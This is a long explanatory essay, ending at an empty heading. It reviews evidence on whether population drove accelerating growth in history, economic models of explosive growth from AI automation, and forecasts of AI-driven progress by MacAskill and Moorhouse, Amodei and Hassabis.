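Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history*, looked for changes that would bring the growth of ten small-scale societies down to zero. They tried lower average fertility, higher average mortality, random year-to-year variation, and occasional disasters. For most of the groups, changing only average fertility or survival required values that nobody has observed in any human society. Combined with periodic catastrophes, a plausible reduction in births or survival was enough. The groups included small-scale farmers as well as hunter-gatherers, according to UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox*, so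 the result doesn't depend on one unusual group.

Tax records show such fluctuations among the Sámi of northern Scandinavia, who were still mainly hunters in the 16th century. Their numbers grew by 1 to 3 per cent a year in good periods. In part of northern Finland, the population crashed after war parties from Russia and Sweden ravaged the area in the late 1570s. It recovered and grew quickly, then crashed again between 1645 and 1655, when officials and the Sámi reported hunger and a shortage of game.

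Radiocarbon counts would miss short population cycles. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it, and added realistic measurement errors. The resulting curve showed the population's average level but none of the cycles. They therefore argue that the slow growth in archaeological records reflects how much food the environment could provide, which for foragers depended mainly on climate.

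Such slow growth also requires births and deaths to balance very closely. Zahid and colleagues calculated that women in Wyoming and Colorado needed an average of 4.11 births each to sustain it. At 4.15 births, growth would have been twice as fast. Nobody can estimate prehistoric birth rates precisely enough to predict growth from them.

This matters for Kremer's theory, which uses population to measure technology. That measure works if population soon grows to the limit set by people's tools and land, and growth of 1 or 2 per cent a year is easily fast enough for that. But if famine, war and disease often kept population well below the limit, or a warmer climate raised the limit, population could rise or fall for centuries without any change in technology.

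### The complexity of stone tools

Stone tools are more direct evidence of technical change. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, counted the distinct steps in making tools from 57 sites. Until about 1.8 million years ago, the sequences had at most about six steps, which apes and untrained people can manage. For the next 1.2 million years they had four to seven, and after about 600,000 years ago they had five to 18.

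Paige and Perreault took the last increase as a sign of cumulative culture. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* explains that in cumulative culture, each generation adds to what it learned from earlier ones, until people have skills that nobody could have invented alone. Kremer's theory depends on people building on one another's ideas in this way, which they seem to have started doing long before farming.

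The tools are therefore evidence of a long but very slow acceleration. The longest toolmaking sequence grew from 7 steps to 18 in 600,000 years, which is less than one and a half doublings. The number of steps also doesn't measure productivity, because a tool that takes twice as many steps to make doesn't necessarily provide twice as much food.

The cause of the change is also unclear. Handaxes stayed much the same for over a million years, and *The acheulean handaxe* describes a marked increase in the pace of change after they disappeared 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. Some researchers attribute this to better brains. But signs of modern behaviour at African sites vanish between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and return later, which is hard to explain if a permanent biological improvement produced them. If brains did improve, the early acceleration is weak evidence of how growth depends on the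 number of people.

### What unreliable data should do to a forecast

Christiano accepted that nobody can trust the figure for AD 1, but this hardly changed his forecast. He argued that removing bad data mostly returns people to what they would have believed without it. Dropping the figure removes the apparent speed-up after AD 1, which supports continuous acceleration, but also the stagnation of the first millennium, which counts against it. He still had the much larger acceleration from the Stone Age to the present, and he thought a continuous process was the simpler explanation. Garfinkel started closer to the economic historians he had read, who mostly treat industrialization as a break.

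They also disagreed about how to measure historical time. Christiano expected growth to change after a certain number of doublings, not a certain number of years. In Roodman's series, output doubled about seven times in the 11,500 years to 1500 and about seven more times in the next 500. Measured in doublings, the poorly recorded period is only about half of the history since the Ice Age, so its long stretches without clear acceleration matter much less. This measure is reasonable if growth causes further growth, but it assumes that the economy's own growth sets the pace of change, which is part of what Garfinkel was questioning.

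Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had often tested the wrong claim, since growth accelerates for any B above zero, not just a B of 1. Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question, and said he had started with a B of 1 and never fully revised the document. The regional radiocarbon graphs were good enough to cast some doubt on a B of 1, but a smaller positive value would be much harder to detect. He gave about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon counts were almost useless for choosing between the two accounts.

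Garfinkel based his doubts about Kremer's explanation on China's history as well as on population figures. Before the Industrial Revolution, China was about as technologically advanced as Britain and had something like thirty times as many people, yet it produced a tiny share of the key inventions. From what he had read, much of China's growth between AD 200 and 1800 came from new crops, such as early-ripening rice from Champa in present-day Vietnam, and from turning marshes and hillsides into fields. A large population doesn't seem to have been enough to produce rapid invention, and population could grow for reasons other than invention.

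One such case doesn't refute Kremer's theory, since Britain could use ideas from elsewhere and luck can affect where and when growth takes off. In Roodman's simulations from 10,000 BC, about a quarter of the runs took off before AD 1. But a theory that allows this much luck is hard to test against a single history, especially one with such poor records. Karnofsky's best guess in *A note on historical economic growth* was that the past fits accelerating growth reasonably but ambiguously, and he was far from confident in that guess.

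## Economic models of growth when AI does the work

Ancient population figures are too unreliable to show whether larger populations invented faster. Economists have instead modeled a feedback loop in which more people would produce more ideas, which would in turn support more people. They have also studied what would stop or restart this loop. Many of their models imply much faster growth if AI can do the work of people, and some of these use no data from before 1900.

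### How the loop worked and why it stopped

In Kremer's loop, more people produce more ideas, and better ideas feed more people. This depends on ideas being easy to share. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in the talk *AI and Economic Growth* that making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, but one new idea can make any number of workers more productive.

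In Roodman's toy economy, where workers, equipment, skills and technology all grow through reinvestment, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 in two generations. If the number of workers stays fixed while the other three keep growing, and workers, equipment and skills matter equally, output goes from 1 to 3.2 to 15.5. Growth is slower but still speeds up, from a 3.2-fold rise in the first generation to a 4.9-fold rise in the second.

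In real economies, the workforce kept growing after the demographic transition, but rising output no longer caused that growth. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), dates this change to about 1880 in developed countries. Many other countries followed later.

If the toy economy were right, growth would have kept accelerating after that, only less sharply. But output per person at the frontier, meaning the countries with the highest incomes and best technology, has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The toy economy doesn't account for technology becoming harder to improve.

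### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with its results. Chipmakers needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years. Research on crop yields and medicine showed similar declines in productivity. For the American economy as a whole, the improvement from a given amount of research halved about every 13 years, and growth held up only because firms and governments kept hiring more researchers.

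Economists often describe this with the equation

growth rate of technology = c × research effort × (level of technology)<sup>−β</sup>,

where c is a constant and β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a β of 3, based on the work by Bloom and his colleagues. Doubling the level of technology then makes the next 1 per cent improvement 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight, times as expensive. Research effort has to grow by 3 per cent a year to keep technology improving by 1 per cent. If research effort stopped growing, the rate of improvement would halve within 33 years and go on falling.

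The equation also shows when an economy's growth will speed up. Imagine an economy that grows by g per cent a year and spends a fixed share of its output on research. Research effort also grows by g per cent, so technology can improve by g/3 per cent. Some other inputs, such as machines, grow with output because people make them out of output. If these reproducible inputs earn a share r of all income, their growth adds r × g per cent. By itself, the economy therefore generates growth of

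(r + 1/3) × g per cent.

If r + 1/3 is more than 1, this is more than the g per cent we started with, and growth speeds up. If the sum is less than 1, growth slows unless something else makes up the difference.

| Economy | Reproducible inputs | Share r | r + 1/3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, land earns a quarter of income | People, tools, animals | 0.75 | 1.08 | Speeds up slightly |
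| United States, 2023 | Machines and buildings | 0.42 | 0.75 | Slows without outside help |
| AI does all the work, 5 per cent goes to land and other fixed inputs | Machines, including AI | 0.95 | 1.28 | Speeds up |

The American share is Jones and Tonetti's figure for private business, and the other two are illustrative. The sum in the first row is close to 1, the level it must exceed for growth to speed up. If land had earned a third of farmers' income, the sum would have been exactly 1 and growth would not have sped up. By this arithmetic, the historical loop was weak, which would help to explain why archaeologists struggle to find any acceleration. A loop that ran on AI would be much stronger. If β were 5 instead of 3, growth would speed up only if reproducible inputs earned more than 80 per cent of income, rather than more than two-thirds.

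Growth in the industrial economy had two outside sources, a growing population and a rising share of people working in research. Davidson thinks it about 75 per cent likely that they explain the steady growth of the last century. Like Roodman, he found that models in which an economy generates all its own growth rarely settle at a constant growth rate. One recent model does, because new firms keep appearing and spread research effort more thinly, but it implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms.

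Economic growth can't rely indefinitely on a growing population or a rising share of people in research. Population growth is slowing, and the share can't rise above 100 per cent. Davidson therefore expects economic growth to slow over the century without AI.

He also considered whether ideas had become much harder to find in the 20th century, which would have ended the acceleration without any change in family size. If that were the cause, adding workers to the economy might not restart the acceleration. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output, even with ideas becoming harder to find as quickly as they did. The demographic transition would also have stopped the acceleration even if ideas had been easier to find. He concluded that the transition was probably the main cause, though he thought it reasonable to be unsure.

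### Buying workers instead of raising them

Davidson asks readers to imagine that Google announces robots that can do any task a person can do, at lower cost. Firms could then spend their profits on more robot workers, as farming families once used surplus grain to raise more children. That earlier feedback loop between output and the number of workers produced superexponential growth, so he thinks superexponential growth should be the default expectation if AI restores the loop.

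Economists who study the 20th century usually assume that extra equipment becomes less and less useful. If a government kept handing out laptops, it would eventually run out of people to use them. AI that could replace both the laptop and its user would remove this limit. When Davidson made that one change to a range of standard models, they typically predicted explosive growth, so the conclusion doesn't depend on what happened among early farmers.

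Restoring the loop doesn't by itself make growth fast. Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20 per cent of output, that capital is worth two and a half years of output, and that 5 per cent of it wears out each year. Investment then adds 8 per cent to the capital stock each year, or 3 per cent after wear. If AI workers cost as much per unit of output as today's capital, full automation would start with growth of about 3 per cent. For 30 per cent growth at the same rates of saving and wear, capital would have to produce output equal to its own cost in about seven months instead of two and a half years. That is possible if a cheap computer can do the work of a well-paid engineer, but population series contain no evidence on what AI will cost.

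Davidson's report examined whether explosive growth, in which the world economy grows by more than 30 per cent a year, was likely before 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a probability of about 80 per cent that transformative AI would arrive by then, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to reject such a high figure. Davidson concluded that it didn't. He put the probability of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30 per cent, and the probability that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, which gives an overall probability of more than 10 per cent.

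Economists surveyed about growth to 2100 were far more confident that this would not happen. All of them thought it at least 90 per cent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average. But the survey showed them only 20th-century growth rates and included no questions about advanced AI, and on average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

Like Garfinkel, Davidson gave some weight to the mere fact that growth had accelerated before. In Roodman's data, growth in gross world product first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500. The pattern gives no reliable date for a third rise, because if the interval had shrunk by the same factor again, growth would have reached 30 per cent around 1940.

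Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the debate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They gave three reasons to expect growth to speed up about tenfold: AI workers would bring back increasing returns, their numbers could multiply quickly, and rapid automation would itself add a great deal of output. They then weighed nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They considered explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought no one could yet be highly confident of it. Among the questions they left open were how strictly governments would regulate AI and how far physical bottlenecks would slow production.

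### Tasks that hold back the rest

The most developed objection starts from an observation by the economist William Baumol. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, while factories make more with fewer workers every decade. As factory goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on services such as concerts, teaching and nursing, where productivity has barely changed. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI and suggest that what is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth more than what people are good at.

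This undermines the calculation in the table, which depends on each input keeping the same share of income. If some essential tasks still need people, people's share of income rises as machines make everything else cheap. The share of reproducible inputs then falls, and the sum can drop back below 1.

Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They calculate how much American output would rise if people could suddenly get unlimited amounts of something for nothing. The answer is

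(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>,

where s is that thing's current share of output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At 0, extra output from one task is useless without more of the rest.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of output) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
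| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited thinking would make the country less than a fifth richer, because people would still have to lay the bricks and turn the patients. But the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if people who stopped doing cognitive work did nothing else. If they were as useful as anyone else in the remaining tasks, they might raise the output of those tasks by as much as half, and total output by nearly 80 per cent.

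A weak link also limits the eventual level of output more tightly than it limits growth along the way. If AI became infinitely productive at all but 5 per cent of tasks, output would rise 3.6-fold with a σ of 0.3 and twentyfold with a σ of 0.5. If this took ten years, growth would average 14 per cent a year in the first case and 35 per cent in the second. Growth could therefore be explosive for a decade and then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 per cent of tasks.

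How long it would take depends on how fast automation spreads, which Jones and Tonetti judge from the past. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its later growth in total factor productivity. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, but this helped only where machines did the work. Jones and Tonetti then built a model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation, and ran it forward in two ways.

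In the first scenario, automation continues as it has across private business. Growth in output per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only about 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

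The historical estimates behind these runs are fragile. To measure how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in an industry and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change.

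A larger difficulty is that the two sides disagree about the speed of automation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts much of his reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because automation would come sooner than Jones considers. Past machines took over one kind of task at a time, so rates from 1950 to 2023 would be a poor guide if a single AI system learned to do most remote work within a few years. They would be a good guide if each job needed its own lengthy adjustments.

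Davidson replies to the weak-link argument by saying that firms have strong reasons to reorganise their work around any task that machines can't do. He accepts that some tasks, such as caring for the sick, might stay human because people want them to. Such tasks may matter a lot, since no improvement in technology would remove that kind of weak link. The size of the effect would also depend on customers, who might pay for a human nurse but not a human accountant.

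Jones adds that weak links could delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers sooner. Many parts of an economy have to improve before it grows much faster, but damage to one essential part can be enough to stop the whole economy. His example is someone using an AI that excels at programming to attack the financial system.

### Experiments, energy and materials

Some research is slow because the processes it studies take time. A trial that follows patients for five years takes at least that long, however capable the people or machines who design it, and an economy growing by 30 per cent a year would nearly quadruple in that time. Researchers with more money can run many trials at once, and better theories or simulations might let them skip some, but neither helps much when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Mathematics and software would then advance much faster than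 medicine or materials, and growth would depend on how much of the economy needed the slower kinds of knowledge.

Materials raise a similar timing problem. A new mine usually takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. In ten years, an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would become about 14 times as large. It would have to rely largely on existing mines, recycling and substitutes unless AI greatly sped up the development of new mines.

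Energy sets a firmer but more distant limit. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use kept pace with output, 30 years of explosive growth would raise it to about 52,000 terawatts, over two-fifths of that sunlight. The waste heat alone would make the planet uninhabitable well before then. Output per unit of energy can rise, as it has in many rich countries, but probably not by a factor of thousands. Explosive growth on Earth could therefore last a decade or two, but not a century. Roodman's simulated economy crashed for a related reason when it ran down its natural resources.

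Davidson mentions these limits more briefly, along with regulation and the time people need to adjust. He replies that the rewards for removing a bottleneck would be huge, and that only one country would need to remove it. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year from 1979 to 2018, and explosive growth of 30 per cent is only about three times that. Some populations of bacteria can double in ten minutes, so physics allows complex systems to grow fast. China is the more useful example, but it was largely catching up with richer economies, and an economy at the frontier has none to copy. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 per cent growth at less than half, and admits that he spent very little time on the question.

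### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

AI could restart the loop in one industry before it does so in the whole economy. Better AI could help researchers find better algorithms, which would in turn improve AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that this might not lead to an intelligence explosion, which Good assumed would follow once a machine could design better machines. Even with no people involved, progress slows down if each improvement adds more to the difficulty of finding the next one than to the researchers' ability to find it.

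Their paper, dated 15 September 2026, sets out the condition for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The condition multiplies three numbers:

- **The return on research.** Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, has roughly tripled each year. So has the effort that companies put into research. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore about 1.
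- **The effect of better algorithms on ability.** Tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points, which makes this number 6.5.
- **The effect of ability on research.** This is how much more research gets done when AI improves by one point, and almost nobody has measured it.

The product exceeds 1 only if the third number exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. At that threshold, an extra point of ability raises research output by 15 per cent, which improves the algorithms by about 15 per cent and adds roughly another point of ability. With a smaller gain, each round adds less than the one before, and the process fades.

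Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the actual gain. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI to software engineers. In a more recent Anthropic survey, engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, below the threshold of 15 per cent, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, so they judge that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they think it is getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

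The result depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. One estimate they list, from 2026, is tenfold each year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return on research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual gain. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. They acknowledge that their conclusion about the present is a best guess from poor data, and they ask AI companies to publish better figures.

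Crossing the threshold might also bring only a spurt. If AI can speed up one stage of a computation but not another, the second stage eventually takes up almost all the time, and further work on the first achieves little. Some stages are also close to a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Even a lasting acceleration might stay within software, mathematics and other work where a machine can quickly check its own answers. Output would then grow much less than the index did. On the other hand, their estimate leaves out a second feedback loop, in which AI that earned more money would pay for more chips and data. This loop would be slower, and it depends on people allowing data centres to be built. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centres in the United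 States.

### What the models take from history

The record before 1880 supports the part of the loop that runs from people to ideas, but only as far as the evidence from Kremer's isolated regions and the long population series allows. Most of the numbers come from the 20th century, including the rate at which ideas get harder to find, the share of income that goes to capital, and the pace at which machines replaced people in particular tasks. All of these describe human researchers and machines that could do only part of a job. To apply them to AI, economists have to assume that ideas get harder to find at the same rate for machines as for people, and that future automation will resemble past automation. They also have to assume, without any historical evidence, that AI will be able to do every essential task, that it will be cheap enough, and that people will let it.

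We can't use past growth to date the change either. Davidson notes that Roodman's fitted curve gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of 30 per cent growth, but that date depends on the curve starting from an unrealistically high growth rate. When he later started the curve at 3.5 per cent, about the recent world average, the date moved to around 2075. Starting at 2 per cent, the recent rate at the frontier, moved it to 2110 or later.

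He also saw a problem that a better starting point would not fix. The curve measures how fast growth accelerated while extra output still led to more people. It can suggest what might happen if AI restored that link, but not when AI will be able to restore it. The new feedback loop might also run at a very different speed, because a company with enough chips can copy a trained AI system in minutes.

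## Forecasts of AI's speed, and the record to 2026

Fitted curves and growth models can't predict when AI will be able to take over most research and other work, or at what cost. Some people who expect this soon have forecast its effects by comparison with past progress, for example a century of technology in a decade, or an industrial revolution at ten times the speed. Only one of these forecasts comes from a detailed calculation, and they don't all refer to the same kind of progress.

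### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines everything people invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving by 1935. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925, and people would have walked on the Moon by the middle of 1929. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier course. Because people would not have thought any faster, the scenario is equivalent to one in which the century takes its usual time but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Unlike Urban's travellers, these people live through every year of change, but they have a tenth of the time to adapt.

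The forecast is based on a calculation of growth in research effort. Human effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, that it would take to match its contribution. They estimated that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends let companies run about 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year.

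They describe this as growing 600 times faster than human effort, because a 25-fold increase is a gain of 2,400 per cent. The ratio between doubling times is smaller, roughly 80, since AI effort would double in under three months and human effort in about 18 years.

Even such fast growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the research. If AI contributed 1 per cent as much as people this year, it would contribute 25 per cent as much as people next year and about six times as much as people the year after. Total research effort could therefore grow at its usual pace for a long time and then suddenly speed up.

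MacAskill and Moorhouse then calculate how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would take. They assume that technology now improves by 1.25 per cent a year, so it would have to improve by about 12.5 per cent a year. Researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, so reaching that speed takes about 21.5 times as much effort, not ten times. Ideas also get harder to find, so effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, or 29-fold over the decade, which brings the total increase to about 620-fold.

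In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer make training runs larger, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Once AI matches human researchers, research effort still grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By their formula, this would bring more than 300 years of progress in ten years.

The apparently large margin between 620 and ten million depends on the assumption that more thinking can largely make up for a shortage of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI researchers could reuse old data, run simulations and design much better experiments. They also point out that average progress could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics stood still. Both replies are reasonable, but the result depends heavily on how quickly extra thinking loses its value.

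They tried one less favourable formula, in which every tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points to the annual rate of progress. A ten-million-fold increase then raises the rate from 1.5 per cent to 19.6 per cent, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. The case is weaker than those figures suggest, because the rate reaches 19.6 per cent only at the end of the decade. If effort grew steadily, the rate would average about 10.6 per cent, which would produce about 70 years of progress in ten. This formula also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

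MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industry to speed up too, once robots can build factories, power plants and more robots. They cite solar panels to show how quickly a manufactured product can get cheaper. Since 1976, the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has fallen by about a quarter with each doubling of capacity. Robots might follow a similar course, but in early 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

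They thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not this century and possible within a decade. They gave roughly even odds that using AI to do AI research would start a self-sustaining feedback loop of accelerating software progress, but their conservative scenario doesn't require one. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

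### Amodei's compressed 21st century

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar figure by different reasoning. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with millions of copies running at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

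He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Scientists could also have made many of them sooner. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He therefore guesses that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

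These examples come from ideas that worked. In 1990, a clever biologist would have seen many neglected ideas besides CRISPR, and would have needed laboratory time to find out which ones worked. Amodei partly agrees. He doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, since many experiments can run at the same time.

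One of his predictions takes the comparison with the last century too literally. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the 20th century, so he considers another doubling, to 150, "on trend". He acknowledges that most of the earlier gain came from preventing premature deaths, especially of children, and that the next doubling would require slowing ageing. But success at preventing premature deaths is little evidence of how long it would take to slow ageing.

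Amodei was less confident about economic growth, because people, laws and institutions limit it more than they limit invention. He described growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He thought this could raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person to China's present level in five to ten years. If the region's income per person grew by 20 per cent a year, it would rise from about $2,000 to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400, close to China's level, after ten. If total income grew at that rate and the population grew by 2.5 per cent a year, income per person would reach only about $9,700 after ten years.

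His later statements do not give an earlier date. The five to ten years in the 2024 essay start when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026, so the earliest date for this progress was about 2031. In January 2026 he argued that powerful AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. Eight months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which again means about 2031 at the earliest.

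In the same essay he called on AI companies to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. Anyone extending the present trend therefore also has to guess whether companies and governments will slow it down.

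### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, makes the boldest comparison and gives the least support for it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he wrote that the impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, would be "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". The essay mainly proposes a body to test advanced models, and it doesn't explain how he arrived at either figure.

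Demis Hassabis has compared AI to ten industrial revolutions for at least a year. Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution,’* reported the comparison from a newspaper interview, and Hassabis repeated it at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He explained that the change would unfold "over a decade instead of a century" (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). He thought there was a very good chance of AGI within five years, but said it still required several major advances, including continuous learning, long-term planning and better memory.

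The speed is easy to interpret, but "10x of the Industrial Revolution" could mean very different amounts of growth. The table treats each forecast as one about economic output and uses world output from 1820 to 1913 to measure the Industrial Revolution.

| Possible meaning | Output after ten years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| A century of growth at 2 per cent a year | 7.2 times | 22% |
| The growth of 1820–1913 | 3.7 times | 14% |
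| Ten times the increase of 1820–1913 | 28 times | 40% |
| Ten times as many doublings as in 1820–1913 | Over 500,000 times | About 270% |

At the highest figure, output would double about every six months, much slower than Hanson's doubling every two weeks. The first row is the natural reading of "a century in a decade". Its growth of 22 per cent a year would count as transformative by some definitions, but falls short of the 30 per cent that defines explosive growth.

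Output needn't follow technology so closely, however, because a new factory design produces nothing until someone builds the factory. Suppose people save a fifth of output, capital earns two-fifths of income, the number of workers stays the same, and capital starts at two and a half times annual output and wears out at 5 per cent a year. A century of technical progress in ten years would then raise output about 4.4-fold, or 16 per cent a year, instead of sevenfold, because investment would not have caught up with the technology.

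Output statistics would also miss some of the benefits of a new cure, as they do with free digital maps. Conversely, output could grow quickly without much new technology if companies built many robots from existing designs. So a forecast about medicine, like Amodei's, implies very little about economic growth.

### Why factories took so long to use electricity

Hassabis compares AGI to fire and electricity rather than to the internet. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also uses electricity, as its main example, to argue that AI will change the economy over decades.

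A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Many factories had several floors to keep the shafts short. When electricity arrived, owners often replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little about how the work was done.

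The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Factory owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build single-story factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings, differently trained workers, and managers who understood what had become possible. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that the gains appeared in American productivity figures only in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's first power station.

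Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go through similar steps, each at its own speed. Researchers invent a better method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organisations then change how they work. Companies can release a new model every few months, but a hospital can't change its procedures, staff training and legal responsibilities that often. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars, for example, performed impressively in demonstrations many years before companies could offer rides without a driver.

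Their argument is strongest against inferring economic growth directly from test scores, and weaker as a forecast of AI that could do the adapting itself. A dynamo could not redesign a factory, but an AI system able to do any remote job could at least draw up the plans, rewrite the software and train the staff.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander, writing with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied that adoption was already faster than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed, because doctors, lawyers and officials had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research to improve AI on the day they finish training it, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt anything. Wide adoption might therefore be slow until AI had become far more capable, and much faster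 afterwards.

Some of the disagreement is about dates. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both camps later agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came in the near future. They still disagreed about whether it would come soon.

### Longer tasks and higher scores

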